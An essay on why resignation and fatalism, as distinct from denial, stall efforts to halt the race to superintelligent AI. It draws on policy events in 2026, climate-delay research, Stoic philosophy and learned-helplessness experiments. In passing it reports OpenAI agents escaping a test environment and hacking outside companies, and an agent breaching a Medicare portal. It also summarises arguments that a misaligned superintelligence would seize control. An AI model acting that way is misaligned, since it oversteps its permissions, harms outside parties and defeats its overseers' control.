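# Resignation and fatalism as obstacles to halting the race to superintelligent AI, and how they differ from denial

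## The race to superintelligence and the calls to halt it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several very rich companies are trying to. Many AI researchers think the attempt could end in human extinction, and since 2023 scientists, campaigners and politicians have been calling for a halt. Some people accept the danger and would welcome a halt, but do nothing to bring one about because they believe nobody can.

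AI systems already beat people at many separate tasks, but a superintelligence under that definition would have to do so at nearly all tasks and by a wide margin. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) defines it similarly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. In American politics, the word is used more loosely. Donald Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has proposed "super intelligence" in its place, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that the White House announced in September 2026 means talks about AI of every kind. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese State Council's notice of the same talks, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater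 Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

The leading contenders are American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On 23 November 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a warning from Meta's chief that "superintelligence is arriving". Chinese companies are somewhat behind. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described these as closing the gap. Governments are competing too. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Trump regards leadership in AI as a central part of the rivalry with China and wants little regulation. This is a race because companies or states each develop AI faster than they would choose to if the others slowed down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI firms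 described this problem in a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which acknowledged that no single lab can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". The money at stake adds to the pressure. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market depends on the story of AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to intervene, argues that if superintelligence is built with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Its argument starts from the claim that AI progress has no natural stopping point at the human level. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and could outplay every human three days later. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and an AI can sometimes be given more computing power simply by connecting more chips. An AI good enough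 to do AI research could also help build a better one, which could do the same in turn, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The institute expects such a system to pursue goals, and to pursue the wrong ones, because developers train these systems instead of writing out their instructions and cannot yet reliably check what aims the training has produced. A machine with the wrong aims and a large advantage in science and war would have little reason to leave people in charge or let them live.

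That is the pessimistic end of the field, but milder versions of the worry are common. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom the institute describes as the three most cited living AI scientists, signed a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton has suggested a 10% chance within 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments, and in April 2024 he put his own estimate above 50%. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who works on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, put the odds above 10% within a decade, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. These estimates are based on personal judgment, not on measurement. Many people reject them. Garekar reported that Trump and his allies dismiss the concerns as overblown or self-serving, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, is more optimistic about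 where AI is going.

### What would count as a halt

A halt is a deliberate stop to developing more capable AI, whether a pause or a lasting ban. People could keep using existing systems. Proposals differ mostly in who would have to agree.

A single company can stop without anyone's permission. OpenAI temporarily paused its model training in 2026 because of a security incident. Such a pause does not bind anyone else, and the company can resume whenever it likes.

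A national law would bind every company in the country at once. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two such laws, a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centers. Data centers are the buildings full of chips where companies train and run their models. The usual objection is that a national law wouldn't bind companies in other countries. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

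An international agreement would answer that objection if the parties could trust it. Each government would need a way to check that the others had stopped, since a secret project could win the race while everyone else kept the rules. No such verification system exists for AI. The closest thing to an official request for one is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. The call does not ask for a halt, but any international halt would need similar arrangements.

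A slowdown, unlike a halt, lets development continue toward the same goal at a lower speed. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said explicitly that the "pacing" he supports does not mean stopping, and that progress would still be rapid but slower than it could be, because safety checks and monitoring take time and money. The most detailed plan comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described the plan's best-known element, placing outside evaluators with desks, access badges and company laptops inside each leading lab, and the coordination that would follow, first among companies, then among democracies, and eventually with authoritarian governments.

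Some proposals fall in between. Anthropic has asked for a mechanism that would make a coordinated pause possible, though no such pause has happened yet. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has written of international rules for deciding when development should "slow or stop". These differences matter for judging pessimism, because someone can consistently think a slowdown achievable and a global ban hopeless. The claim that "it can't be stopped" is therefore hard to assess without knowing what stopping would involve.

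### The calls, from March 2023 to December 2026

The first call to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The labs were to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. As evidence that such restraint was possible, a footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics. The Decoder named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart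 Russell among the signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810.

No leading lab announced the pause and no government imposed the moratorium. Musk launched an AI company of his own, xAI, that July. What governments organised instead was a series of summits, beginning in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where ministers met the heads of the main labs. At the next one, in Seoul in 2024, companies gave voluntary safety commitments. Calls for something stronger came back in 2025 and multiplied in the second half of 2026:

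- In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, now with 134,015 signatures, for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it.
- On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported.
- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, an event that turned Altman toward pacing.
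- On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk agreed with him, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.
- On 13 September Trump played down the need to check AI development and said that winning the competition with China would help to deal with the risks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).
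- On 21 September leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the President of the European Commission, issued the call for control of frontier models, without the United States or China.
- On 22 September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing" and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).
- On 23 September the heads of major AI firms asked the UN to regulate their technology, and Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole, in the account of AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).
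- The same day the campaigner Andrea Miotti asked for an outright ban (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).
- On 26 September, after a summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November, a result that Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, placed well short of a major breakthrough.
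- On 9 November six governments and ten companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them, promised a common framework for testing the most capable models and managing their risks, in the text published as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).
- On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.
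- On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

At the start of December 2026, the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, were talking about AI incidents, but neither had committed to slowing down. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent had set out the American position that the two sides would share testing methods and warn each other of serious incidents while continuing to compete (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The leading companies were divided over a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted one but kept developing more capable models, while Meta's Zuckerberg had pushed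 back against the idea.

### Wanting a halt without expecting one

In opinion polls, large majorities want AI development to go more slowly, and the people who run the leading companies say in public that their product could be a danger to everyone. Yet people on all sides say that nothing can stop it, even though one would expect a technology with so many worried opponents to be in political trouble.

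The original claim was often narrower than the claim that the race cannot be stopped. The employees who signed the petition said that no lab can stop alone, so they asked for a joint arrangement. Johnson's point was about the downsides of a moratorium. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties, which is discouraging, but those treaties were signed. Amodei came closest to the full claim in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he could see no way to persuade authoritarian states to stop if the democracies did. By September he was proposing to try to coordinate with them anyway.

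People who consider the danger grave can still believe it is avoidable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects extinction on the present course but holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said after the UN meetings that world leaders' response should dispel the idea that disaster is inevitable. Those who think it is inevitable may still turn out to be right.

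Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. Resignation is giving up on changing an outcome while still wanting a different one. Denial is refusing to accept that a danger is real or serious despite having seen evidence that it is.

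## How fatalism differs from denial

Someone who thinks superintelligence is harmless and someone who thinks it is unstoppable may behave in exactly the same way. Neither of them writes to a legislator, gives money to a campaign or changes a vote. The difference shows up when somebody tries to persuade them, because proof of the danger could change the sceptic's mind but would tell the fatalist nothing new. Working for a halt normally takes five beliefs:

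1. The danger is real.
2. A halt would reduce it.
3. A halt is achievable.
4. Effort makes a halt more likely.
5. The effort is worth its cost.

People in denial reject the first step in this chain, the danger itself, so they have no reason to think about the rest. Fatalists may accept the danger and agree that a halt would reduce it, but they reject the idea that effort makes a halt more likely, usually because they think a halt isn't achievable. Fatalists can also be optimistic. Someone who is sure that governments will step in before anything terrible happens also believes that effort makes no difference, and is just as idle.

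Resignation is something people do rather than something they believe, so it isn't tied to any one belief. Fatalism is an obvious cause. But a campaigner can also give up while still thinking a halt is possible, because the work has used up too much money, sleep or goodwill at the office. And some people don't accept that a halt would reduce the danger. If Trump is right that beating China would help with the risks, stopping would leave the United States less able to cope with them.

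### The arithmetic of doing nothing

A short formula shows how the beliefs combine:

gain from acting = p × L × d − c

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, L is the loss it would bring, d is how much acting raises the chance of a halt, and c is the burden of acting. Someone who reasons this way acts when the result is above zero. Suppose L is 100 and c is 1, which makes the catastrophe a hundred times as bad as the burden of campaigning. All the numbers are made up.

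| Person | p | d | p × L × d | After subtracting c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denier | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| Fatalist | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| Denier, once p rises to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 4 |
| Fatalist, once p rises to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.025 | −0.975 |
| Fatalist, once d rises to 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

At the start both people put the value of acting at 0.01 before cost, so neither acts. If news persuades both that the chance of catastrophe is one half, the denier starts campaigning but the fatalist is hardly affected. Even if the fatalist thought catastrophe certain, he would not act, because he would still value acting at only 0.05. He needs a higher d, which psychologists would call a stronger sense of efficacy. At his original p, he breaks even when d reaches 0.05. Good news about campaigning has just as little effect on the denier. Even if a single letter from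 him were certain to bring about a halt, he would value writing it at only 0.1.

A strict fatalist would put d at exactly zero, which differs importantly from 0.0005 when L is large. Someone who counts everybody's death, and not only their own, might set L at a million instead of 100. Even the mild fatalist's 0.0005 then gives a product of 100, far above the cost, but if d is zero, the product is zero however large the loss. Many people distrust such calculations, with some reason, because a large enough loss multiplied by a tiny chance can justify almost anything.

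The formula assumes that a halt would remove the whole danger. It also leaves out the benefits that would be lost in a halt, such as new medicines and economic growth. With p at 0.2 and L at 100, the expected loss is 20. Anyone who values those benefits at more than 20 would turn down a halt even if it took no effort to bring about, and that person is neither in denial nor resigned.

### Whether resignation is itself a kind of denial

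Cohen (2001), in *States of Denial*, used the word "denial" much more broadly. He was a sociologist who grew up in South Africa under apartheid and later lived in Israel for eighteen years, and in both countries he met people who knew about terrible things and carried on as usual. He divided their reactions into three forms according to what exactly they denied:

- Literal denial is the assertion that something did not happen or is not true.
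- Interpretive denial accepts the raw facts and gives them another meaning, as when officials admit to "moderate physical pressure" and reject the word torture.
- Implicatory denial accepts both the facts and their usual meaning, and denies or plays down what follows from them, such as a duty to help.

Arguments about AI come in the same forms. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) wrote "It is not coming" and said that everyone who tells the story of AI doom is selling something. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, accepted that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal, but took the breach as evidence that the real danger from AI is mundane and that the labs' fixation on a "machine god" makes it worse. The implicatory form appears mostly as an accusation. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has argued for naming and shaming people who fuel an AI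 race "whose perils they understand", in the words of Bloggingheads.tv (2026).

A denial is not necessarily false or evasive. Cohen allowed that a literal denial may be a statement of fact made in good faith. Messer may turn out to be right that no catastrophe is coming, and a security specialist could defend Korman's reading of the Medicare breach.

Resignation looks like a natural case of implicatory denial. Cohen's list of standard excuses includes "What can an ordinary person do?", which is roughly what a resigned person says. In 1990 he began research for the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem on the torture of Palestinian detainees. Officials rejected the findings or renamed the practices, while liberals were uneasy for a time and then began to say that nothing could change until there was a political solution. Cohen thought of such reactions as more denial, though he admitted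 that he had done so "glibly". One of his book's epigraphs, the philosopher Wang Yang-ming's "To know and not to act is not to know", would make resignation denial by definition.

But Cohen also wrote that excuses of this type "may be perfectly justified, both morally and factually". A newspaper reader can do nothing about death squads in Colombia, and trying to stop a mugging may be stupid. He objected to passivity in people who know what they can and should do, have the means to do it and run no risk. Few people who have given up on halting AI are in that position, because they doubt that anything would work. Many of them fully accept that somebody ought to stop the race but think nobody can.

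Resignation is sometimes implicatory denial and sometimes an honest conclusion. Offering the person an action that would plausibly work and that they could manage can help to show which it is. If they take it, their passivity rested on a belief about what was possible. If they promptly find another reason not to act, the belief was probably an excuse. Even then, they have not denied the danger itself, so they are not in denial in the narrower sense.

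### Surrender as an argument for delay

Researchers on climate politics have similarly distinguished denying a problem from giving up on it. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) collected arguments people use to justify doing little about climate change without denying it. They began with a list drawn from their own experience as social scientists, then refined it using written testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media coverage from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. The final list has twelve discourses, or recurring lines of argument, in four classes, each of which amounts to answering "no" to a question about climate policy.

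| Class | Question | Discourses |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Is it our responsibility to act? | Individualism, whataboutism, the "free rider" excuse |
| Push non-transformative solutions | Are transformative changes necessary? | Technological optimism, fossil fuel solutionism, "all talk, little action", "no sticks, just carrots" |
| Emphasize the downsides | Is action desirable, given the costs? | Appeal to social justice, appeal to well-being, policy perfectionism |
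| Surrender | Is it still possible to act? | "Change is impossible", doomism |

Lamb and colleagues distinguish all of these from denying the science, doubting that the effects will be serious and attacking the scientists personally. One form of surrender, "change is impossible", is the claim that politics or human nature will defeat any strong policy. They quote a *New York Times* opinion article that called an end to carbon emissions within ten years "scarcely imaginable, much less feasible". Doomism is the claim that it is already too late. Their example is a *New Yorker* article which argued that people should admit they cannot prevent a climate apocalypse and prepare for it.

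All four classes have counterparts in the debate about AI. Amodei's argument in January 2026 that he saw no way to persuade authoritarian states to stop if the democracies did resembled the free rider excuse, which says that others will take advantage of whoever goes first. The Trump administration's plan, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* described it, is an example of non-transformative solutions, with nods toward child safety and household electricity bills but an unchanged goal of American "dominance". Speaker Johnson emphasized a downside when he objected that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. His remark would also fit under redirected responsibility, where Lamb and colleagues put a similar complaint, Trump's claim that the Paris climate agreement was about other countries "gaining a financial advantage over the United States".

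Surrender appears in a forum thread called *Open letter to doomers*. A commenter there expects superintelligence, thinks it very likely that AI will take over, and writes that racing towards it "is not the way things should be". But the commenter doubts that anyone can pause the race, partly because companies and states are competing, and partly because the knowledge of how to build AI has spread so widely. The first reason is a "change is impossible" argument, and the second is closer to doomism. The commenter has therefore turned to alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right aims, and hopes for a breakthrough that AI itself may help to bring about. This hope adds some technological optimism to the surrender. Lamb and colleagues note that people often use these arguments together.

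The typology has limits even when applied to climate. Lamb and colleagues did not measure how often people use each argument or what effect it has. Carbon Brief's *How discourses of delay are used to slow climate action* acknowledges that the arguments "all contain a grain of truth". Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, added that supporters of action can also cause delay, for instance by insisting on transformation and rejecting incremental change. An AI campaigner who rejected every slowdown as a distraction from a permanent ban would be open to the same criticism.

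A bigger difficulty in applying the scheme to AI is that "delay" implies agreement about what should eventually be done. Climate scientists broadly agree that emissions have to fall, but AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic, and many people who fear it do not want a halt. Someone who emphasizes the drawbacks of a moratorium may simply think it is a bad idea, in which case they are not delaying anything. The distinction between surrender and denial still applies to AI, because surrendering to a threat requires believing it is real.

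### The idle argument

The idea that effort makes no difference is much older than AI. Greek philosophers called it the *argos logos*, the idle or lazy argument, and Cicero set it out in *De Fato* in 44 BC. A sick man is fated either to recover or not to recover, and his fate will be the same whether or not he calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. By the same reasoning, a fatalist, whether cheerful or gloomy, can conclude that there is no point in campaigning for a halt to the AI race, because the halt is either fated to happen or fated not to.

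Bailly points out in *Stoicism*, a set of university notes, that the argument applies to just about any future event. A person who accepted it for AI would therefore also have to stop looking before crossing the road. That is a good reason to suspect the argument contains a mistake, though it doesn't show where the mistake is.

Chrysippus, a Stoic who believed that everything happens by fate, tried to find the flaw in the argument that calling a doctor is pointless if fate has settled whether the patient recovers. According to Cicero, he distinguished simple from compound facts about the future. "Socrates will die on this day" is simple, because Socrates will die then whatever he does. "Laius will father Oedipus" is compound, because it cannot come true unless Laius sleeps with a woman. Likewise, Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Chrysippus called such linked events "confatal",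 meaning that if fate has settled the outcome, it has also settled the steps that lead to it. A patient fated to recover may recover because he calls the doctor.

So an outcome may be certain and still depend on what people do. Suppose someone with perfect foresight could see today that no halt will ever happen. That might be true only because everyone who wanted a halt stayed at home. In the formula, d is the difference that acting makes, and even a perfectly accurate forecast of whether a halt will come does not reveal how large d is.

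Chrysippus's distinction also allows fatalists to argue that superintelligence, like the death of Socrates, will come whatever anyone does. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because superintelligence would not come if the thousands of people who design chips, build data centers and train models all stopped. The claim is more plausible for a single engineer or a single country, since others may carry on. But it then becomes a claim about how competitors would behave, which has to be supported with evidence about them rather than by an appeal to fate.

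Ancient and modern philosophers have found Chrysippus's reply too easy. In Cicero's account, Carneades argued that if prior causes bind everything together, nothing is in our power. Since some things plainly are in our power, he concluded, not everything can happen by fate. Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will* quotes a modern objection by Keith Seddon, that if the call to the doctor was fated too, it is hard to see how the patient made it freely. These are serious objections to the Stoic view of freedom, but they don't show that doctors are useless, which the idle argument requires.

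*Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends another version of the lazy argument as a sound objection to the Stoics. But fatalists about AI seldom appeal to determinism. The commenter in the forum thread thinks governments could pause the race and expects that they won't. The arguments of Chrysippus and Carneades don't show whether that expectation is correct.

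### Doubters, enthusiasts and pessimists

Several positions can be mistaken for denial or fatalism. The most important is reasoned doubt about the danger, and Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is a good test case. On 23 November 2026, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) examined the forecast "AI 2027". In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He had been arguing about such scenarios all autumn with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast and puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker grants that AI has real dangers, but in the earlier *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous".

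His main argument is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He concludes that it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a single quantity and extrapolate from animals, through dull and clever humans, to an all-knowing machine.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to level off just below human ability. Abilities also tend to rise together, so the AIs that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training. Alexander also reminded Pinker that he guessed in 2022 that larger models would not overcome failures at very simple sums, and that he wrote of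 the AI of the day in 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 managed the sums, and Alexander noted that an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander clearly has the stronger argument about how capable AI would become, but how dangerous it would be is a separate question. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, lists among Pinker's other questions whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, and progress in mathematics doesn't answer that. The agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment is more direct evidence, but people also disagree about how to interpret it. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviewed another doubter, who has his own account of what such incidents did and did not show.

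Reasoned doubt rests on arguments and would change with evidence. Pinker gives arguments, and he has told Alexander that bets should be about "verifiable predictions", so he accepts a test that could prove him wrong. His record on capabilities is a reason to trust his forecasts less, but it doesn't show that he is in denial. Cohen described the paradox that calling somebody's "I didn't know" a denial assumes that the person did know. Similarly, calling Pinker a denier assumes that the evidence for catastrophe is so strong that he must be looking away from it. An intelligent person can consider the whole case for expecting extinction and remain unconvinced, because it depends on a long argument and on personal estimates, which Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker as calling "moods with decimal points".

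Doubters who discuss only the other side's motives have a weaker argument. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presents AI doom as a story the industry itself has imposed, and Messer makes a similar remark about people selling something. They may be right about the marketing, but companies have sold real dangers before, and a story can still be true when it benefits the people telling it.

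Approval of the race is different again. An enthusiast may think the danger is small, or may accept it and judge the benefits larger. Messer expects "the most magical age in human history", and the American government wants to win. When such people say that nobody can stop AI, they are fatalists if they mean it, but they cannot be resigned, because resignation requires wanting a different outcome. A person can also fear AI and oppose a ban. According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, although Alexander's estimate of the danger is far higher.

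The position closest to fatalism is reasoned pessimism about a halt. A pessimist thinks that efforts to stop the race will probably fail, gives reasons, and can say what would change the forecast. The commenter in *Open letter to doomers* is mostly a pessimist of this kind. The commenter thinks that a pause is "not impossible" and that a catastrophe well short of extinction might shock governments into hesitating, unless a war drew attention away from it. A fatalist would not add such conditions, because they would expect the same outcome whatever happened. The commenter has given up on one remedy, but not on the outcome. They are not working for a halt, but they work on alignment and try not to get in the way of those who still campaign.

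### From one position to another

People don't always stay in one of these positions. The best evidence comes from climate politics, where arguments against acting have shifted over the years from denial towards delay. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, reviewed studies of such arguments and found that only one had tracked whether particular people or organisations made this shift. That study included a case of the opposite shift, from delay to denial. The overall shift could therefore have come from deniers changing their arguments or from new people joining the debate.

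Evidence of one person moving between fatalism and denial is mostly testimony. Cohen wrote that as a young man in South Africa he knew something was deeply wrong but could not live with that knowledge all the time, and that it would switch itself on or, more often, off without any decision of his own. A person resigned to superintelligence has a similar reason to let the danger fade from mind, because believing in a catastrophe one cannot prevent is unpleasant and serves no purpose. That person could easily go from fatalism to denial. With d at 0.0005 in the formula, cutting p from 0.2 to 0.001 changes no decision, so they would act as before and nothing in their life would reveal the error.

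People could plausibly also slide from one position to another without learning anything new about AI. A pessimist who keeps repeating "it probably won't work" may eventually drop the "probably". A resigned engineer may reason that if superintelligence is coming anyway, decent people should be the ones to build it, and then take a job doing so. After a few good years, the race may no longer seem so bad to that engineer.

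Because these positions overlap, it is easy to mislabel an opponent, and all sides do it. The person who started the forum thread believes that aligning a superintelligence is impossible and calls anyone who disagrees an "accelerationist", including Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of a halt. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of online attacks that cast the concerns of people who warn about AI as a "psyop" that may serve the big technology companies. Johnston attributes much of the backlash to industry insiders, but grants that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings. Alexander accused Pinker of spreading claims that Alexander and others fear AI only because they are male, and that nobody should trust them because they live unconventionally. Pinker replied that he had attacked ideas and never called Alexander names.

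Lamb and Mattila have tried to make such judgments fairer. They suggest considering whether speakers have material interests at stake, whether their behaviour matches their words, and their record. They also consider whether someone raises many objections at once, leaves it unclear whether anything should be done, or speaks as a professional communicator. They admit that judging intent is subjective, and they warn against using the charge of delay to stifle citizens' real concerns.

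The test of interests is less useful for AI than for climate. An oil company that plays down climate change has an obvious motive. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the technology they warn about, so critics can read a motive into both their warnings and their refusal to stop alone. Campaigners for a halt also have a motive to call every pessimist a fatalist, because pessimism makes people less likely to join them. If a pessimist has good evidence that a halt will fail, calling them a fatalist is as unfair as calling Pinker a denier.

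## Learned helplessness and the loss of a sense of control

In the formula for the gain from acting, d is the difference that acting makes to the chance of a halt. The fatalist does not act because he puts d close to zero. He may have reached that belief by thinking about how governments and companies behave, or by trying things that did nothing until he stopped trying. Psychologists call the second process learned helplessness, in which passivity learned from events a person could not control carries over to events the person can control.

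### The dogs that stopped jumping

Researchers discovered learned helplessness by accident. In the 1960s Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, gave dogs 64 electric shocks, each paired with a tone. Most of these dogs later failed to learn to escape a shock by jumping over a small hurdle, which other dogs learned easily. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, recall how two younger students in the same laboratory, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, came to suspect that the dogs' lack of control over the shocks, rather than the shocks themselves, caused this failure.

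To separate the effect of shocks from the effect of having no control over them, Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, divided 24 mongrel dogs into three groups of eight. They strapped each dog in the first group into a harness and gave it 64 shocks, about 90 seconds apart, which it could end by pressing a panel with its head. The second group got the same number of shocks in the same harness, but their panels did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the corresponding shock had lasted, on average, for the first group. The third group got no shocks in the harness.

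A day later, every dog went into a box with two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed and, ten seconds later, an electric current came through the floor. The dog could avoid or stop the shock by jumping the barrier. If it had not jumped within a minute, the trial ended.

| Treatment on the first day | Average time to jump | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
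|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could stop | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Shocks the dog could not stop | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Both shocked groups had received the same amount of shock on average, so pain alone could not explain the difference. The dogs without control had mostly given up pressing the panel after about 30 shocks. In the box, some of them ended the shock once or twice by jumping the barrier, but then went back to sitting through it, apparently without learning from their success.

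Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shock. In their later work they defined control by comparing two probabilities:

control = P(outcome if one acts) − P(outcome if one does not act)

An outcome is uncontrollable when the difference is zero for everything an animal could do. d is this same difference, with a halt as the outcome. The dogs had correctly learned that the difference was zero in the harness, then wrongly assumed it was also zero in the box.

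Overmier and Seligman had earlier found no helplessness in dogs that had 48 hours between the harness and the test in the box. But when Seligman and Maier retested the six worst dogs a week after they had failed in the box, five still failed every time. Rest helped only if it came before a dog had failed in the box.

In a second experiment, nine dogs first had ten trials in the box, where they could escape shocks by jumping. They then had a session of inescapable shocks in the harness before returning to the box, where they escaped about as well as dogs that had never had the harness shocks. For nine other dogs, jumping did not stop the shocks in the first box session, and these dogs were not protected from the effect of the harness. This suggests that early success protected the first group, rather than familiarity with the box. In the harness, the protected dogs had also pressed the panel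 more often than dogs without that early success. Pressing it did not stop the shocks, but the same persistence helped them later in the box.

### From dogs to students

*Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness* (Hiroto, 1974) repeated the three-group design with 96 psychology students and a loud tone in place of the shocks. One group could stop the tone with a button. Another group had a button that did nothing, although a recorded voice had told them, "there is something you can do to stop it". A third group skipped this stage. All three groups then used a box with a sliding knob that turned the tone off when moved to the correct side. Over 18 trials, students who had been unable to stop the earlier tone failed to turn it off more than half the time, compared with 13% for those who had a working button and 11% for those who had heard no earlier tone.

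The experiment did not match the dog experiments perfectly. Students without control heard five seconds of noise per trial, while those with control heard only 1.4, though both groups rated the tone as about equally unpleasant. Most students were also not helpless in any strong sense. About a third of the no-control group never managed three escapes in a row, compared with 8% in the other groups.

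Hiroto also told half the students that stopping the tone depended on their skill, and the other half that the experimenter controlled the solution and that "this is a guessing game". Students in the guessing group prevented the tone from starting on 3.2 of 18 trials, compared with 6.1 in the skill group. Students who generally attributed events to luck or other people did similarly worse than those who attributed them to their own actions. Neither the instructions nor this outlook changed how often students failed to escape altogether, so what students were told affected them less than what they experienced. But the instructions still had some effect, which matters for AI because most people have only been told that nobody can stop it.

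Hiroto and Seligman (1975) then found that helplessness carried over between different tasks. Students who had been given unsolvable problems were worse at escaping noise, and students who had been exposed to inescapable noise were worse at anagrams. But *Effects of experimentally induced expectancies of external control* (1974) reported a different result. In that experiment, 28 undergraduates worked on learning tasks with random rewards, and those expected to become helpless afterwards tried harder than the others to control something unpleasant. The proposed explanation was that a little failure may provoke people to fight, and only a larger amount may make them stop.

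### "I cannot" and "nobody can"

A student who cannot turn off a noise may decide that he is bad at such puzzles or that the puzzle has no solution. The original theory of learned helplessness treated both conclusions alike. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale argued in *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (1978) that this was a mistake, because people who find themselves helpless ask why, and their answer determines how far the helplessness spreads, how long it lasts and whether it lowers their self-esteem.

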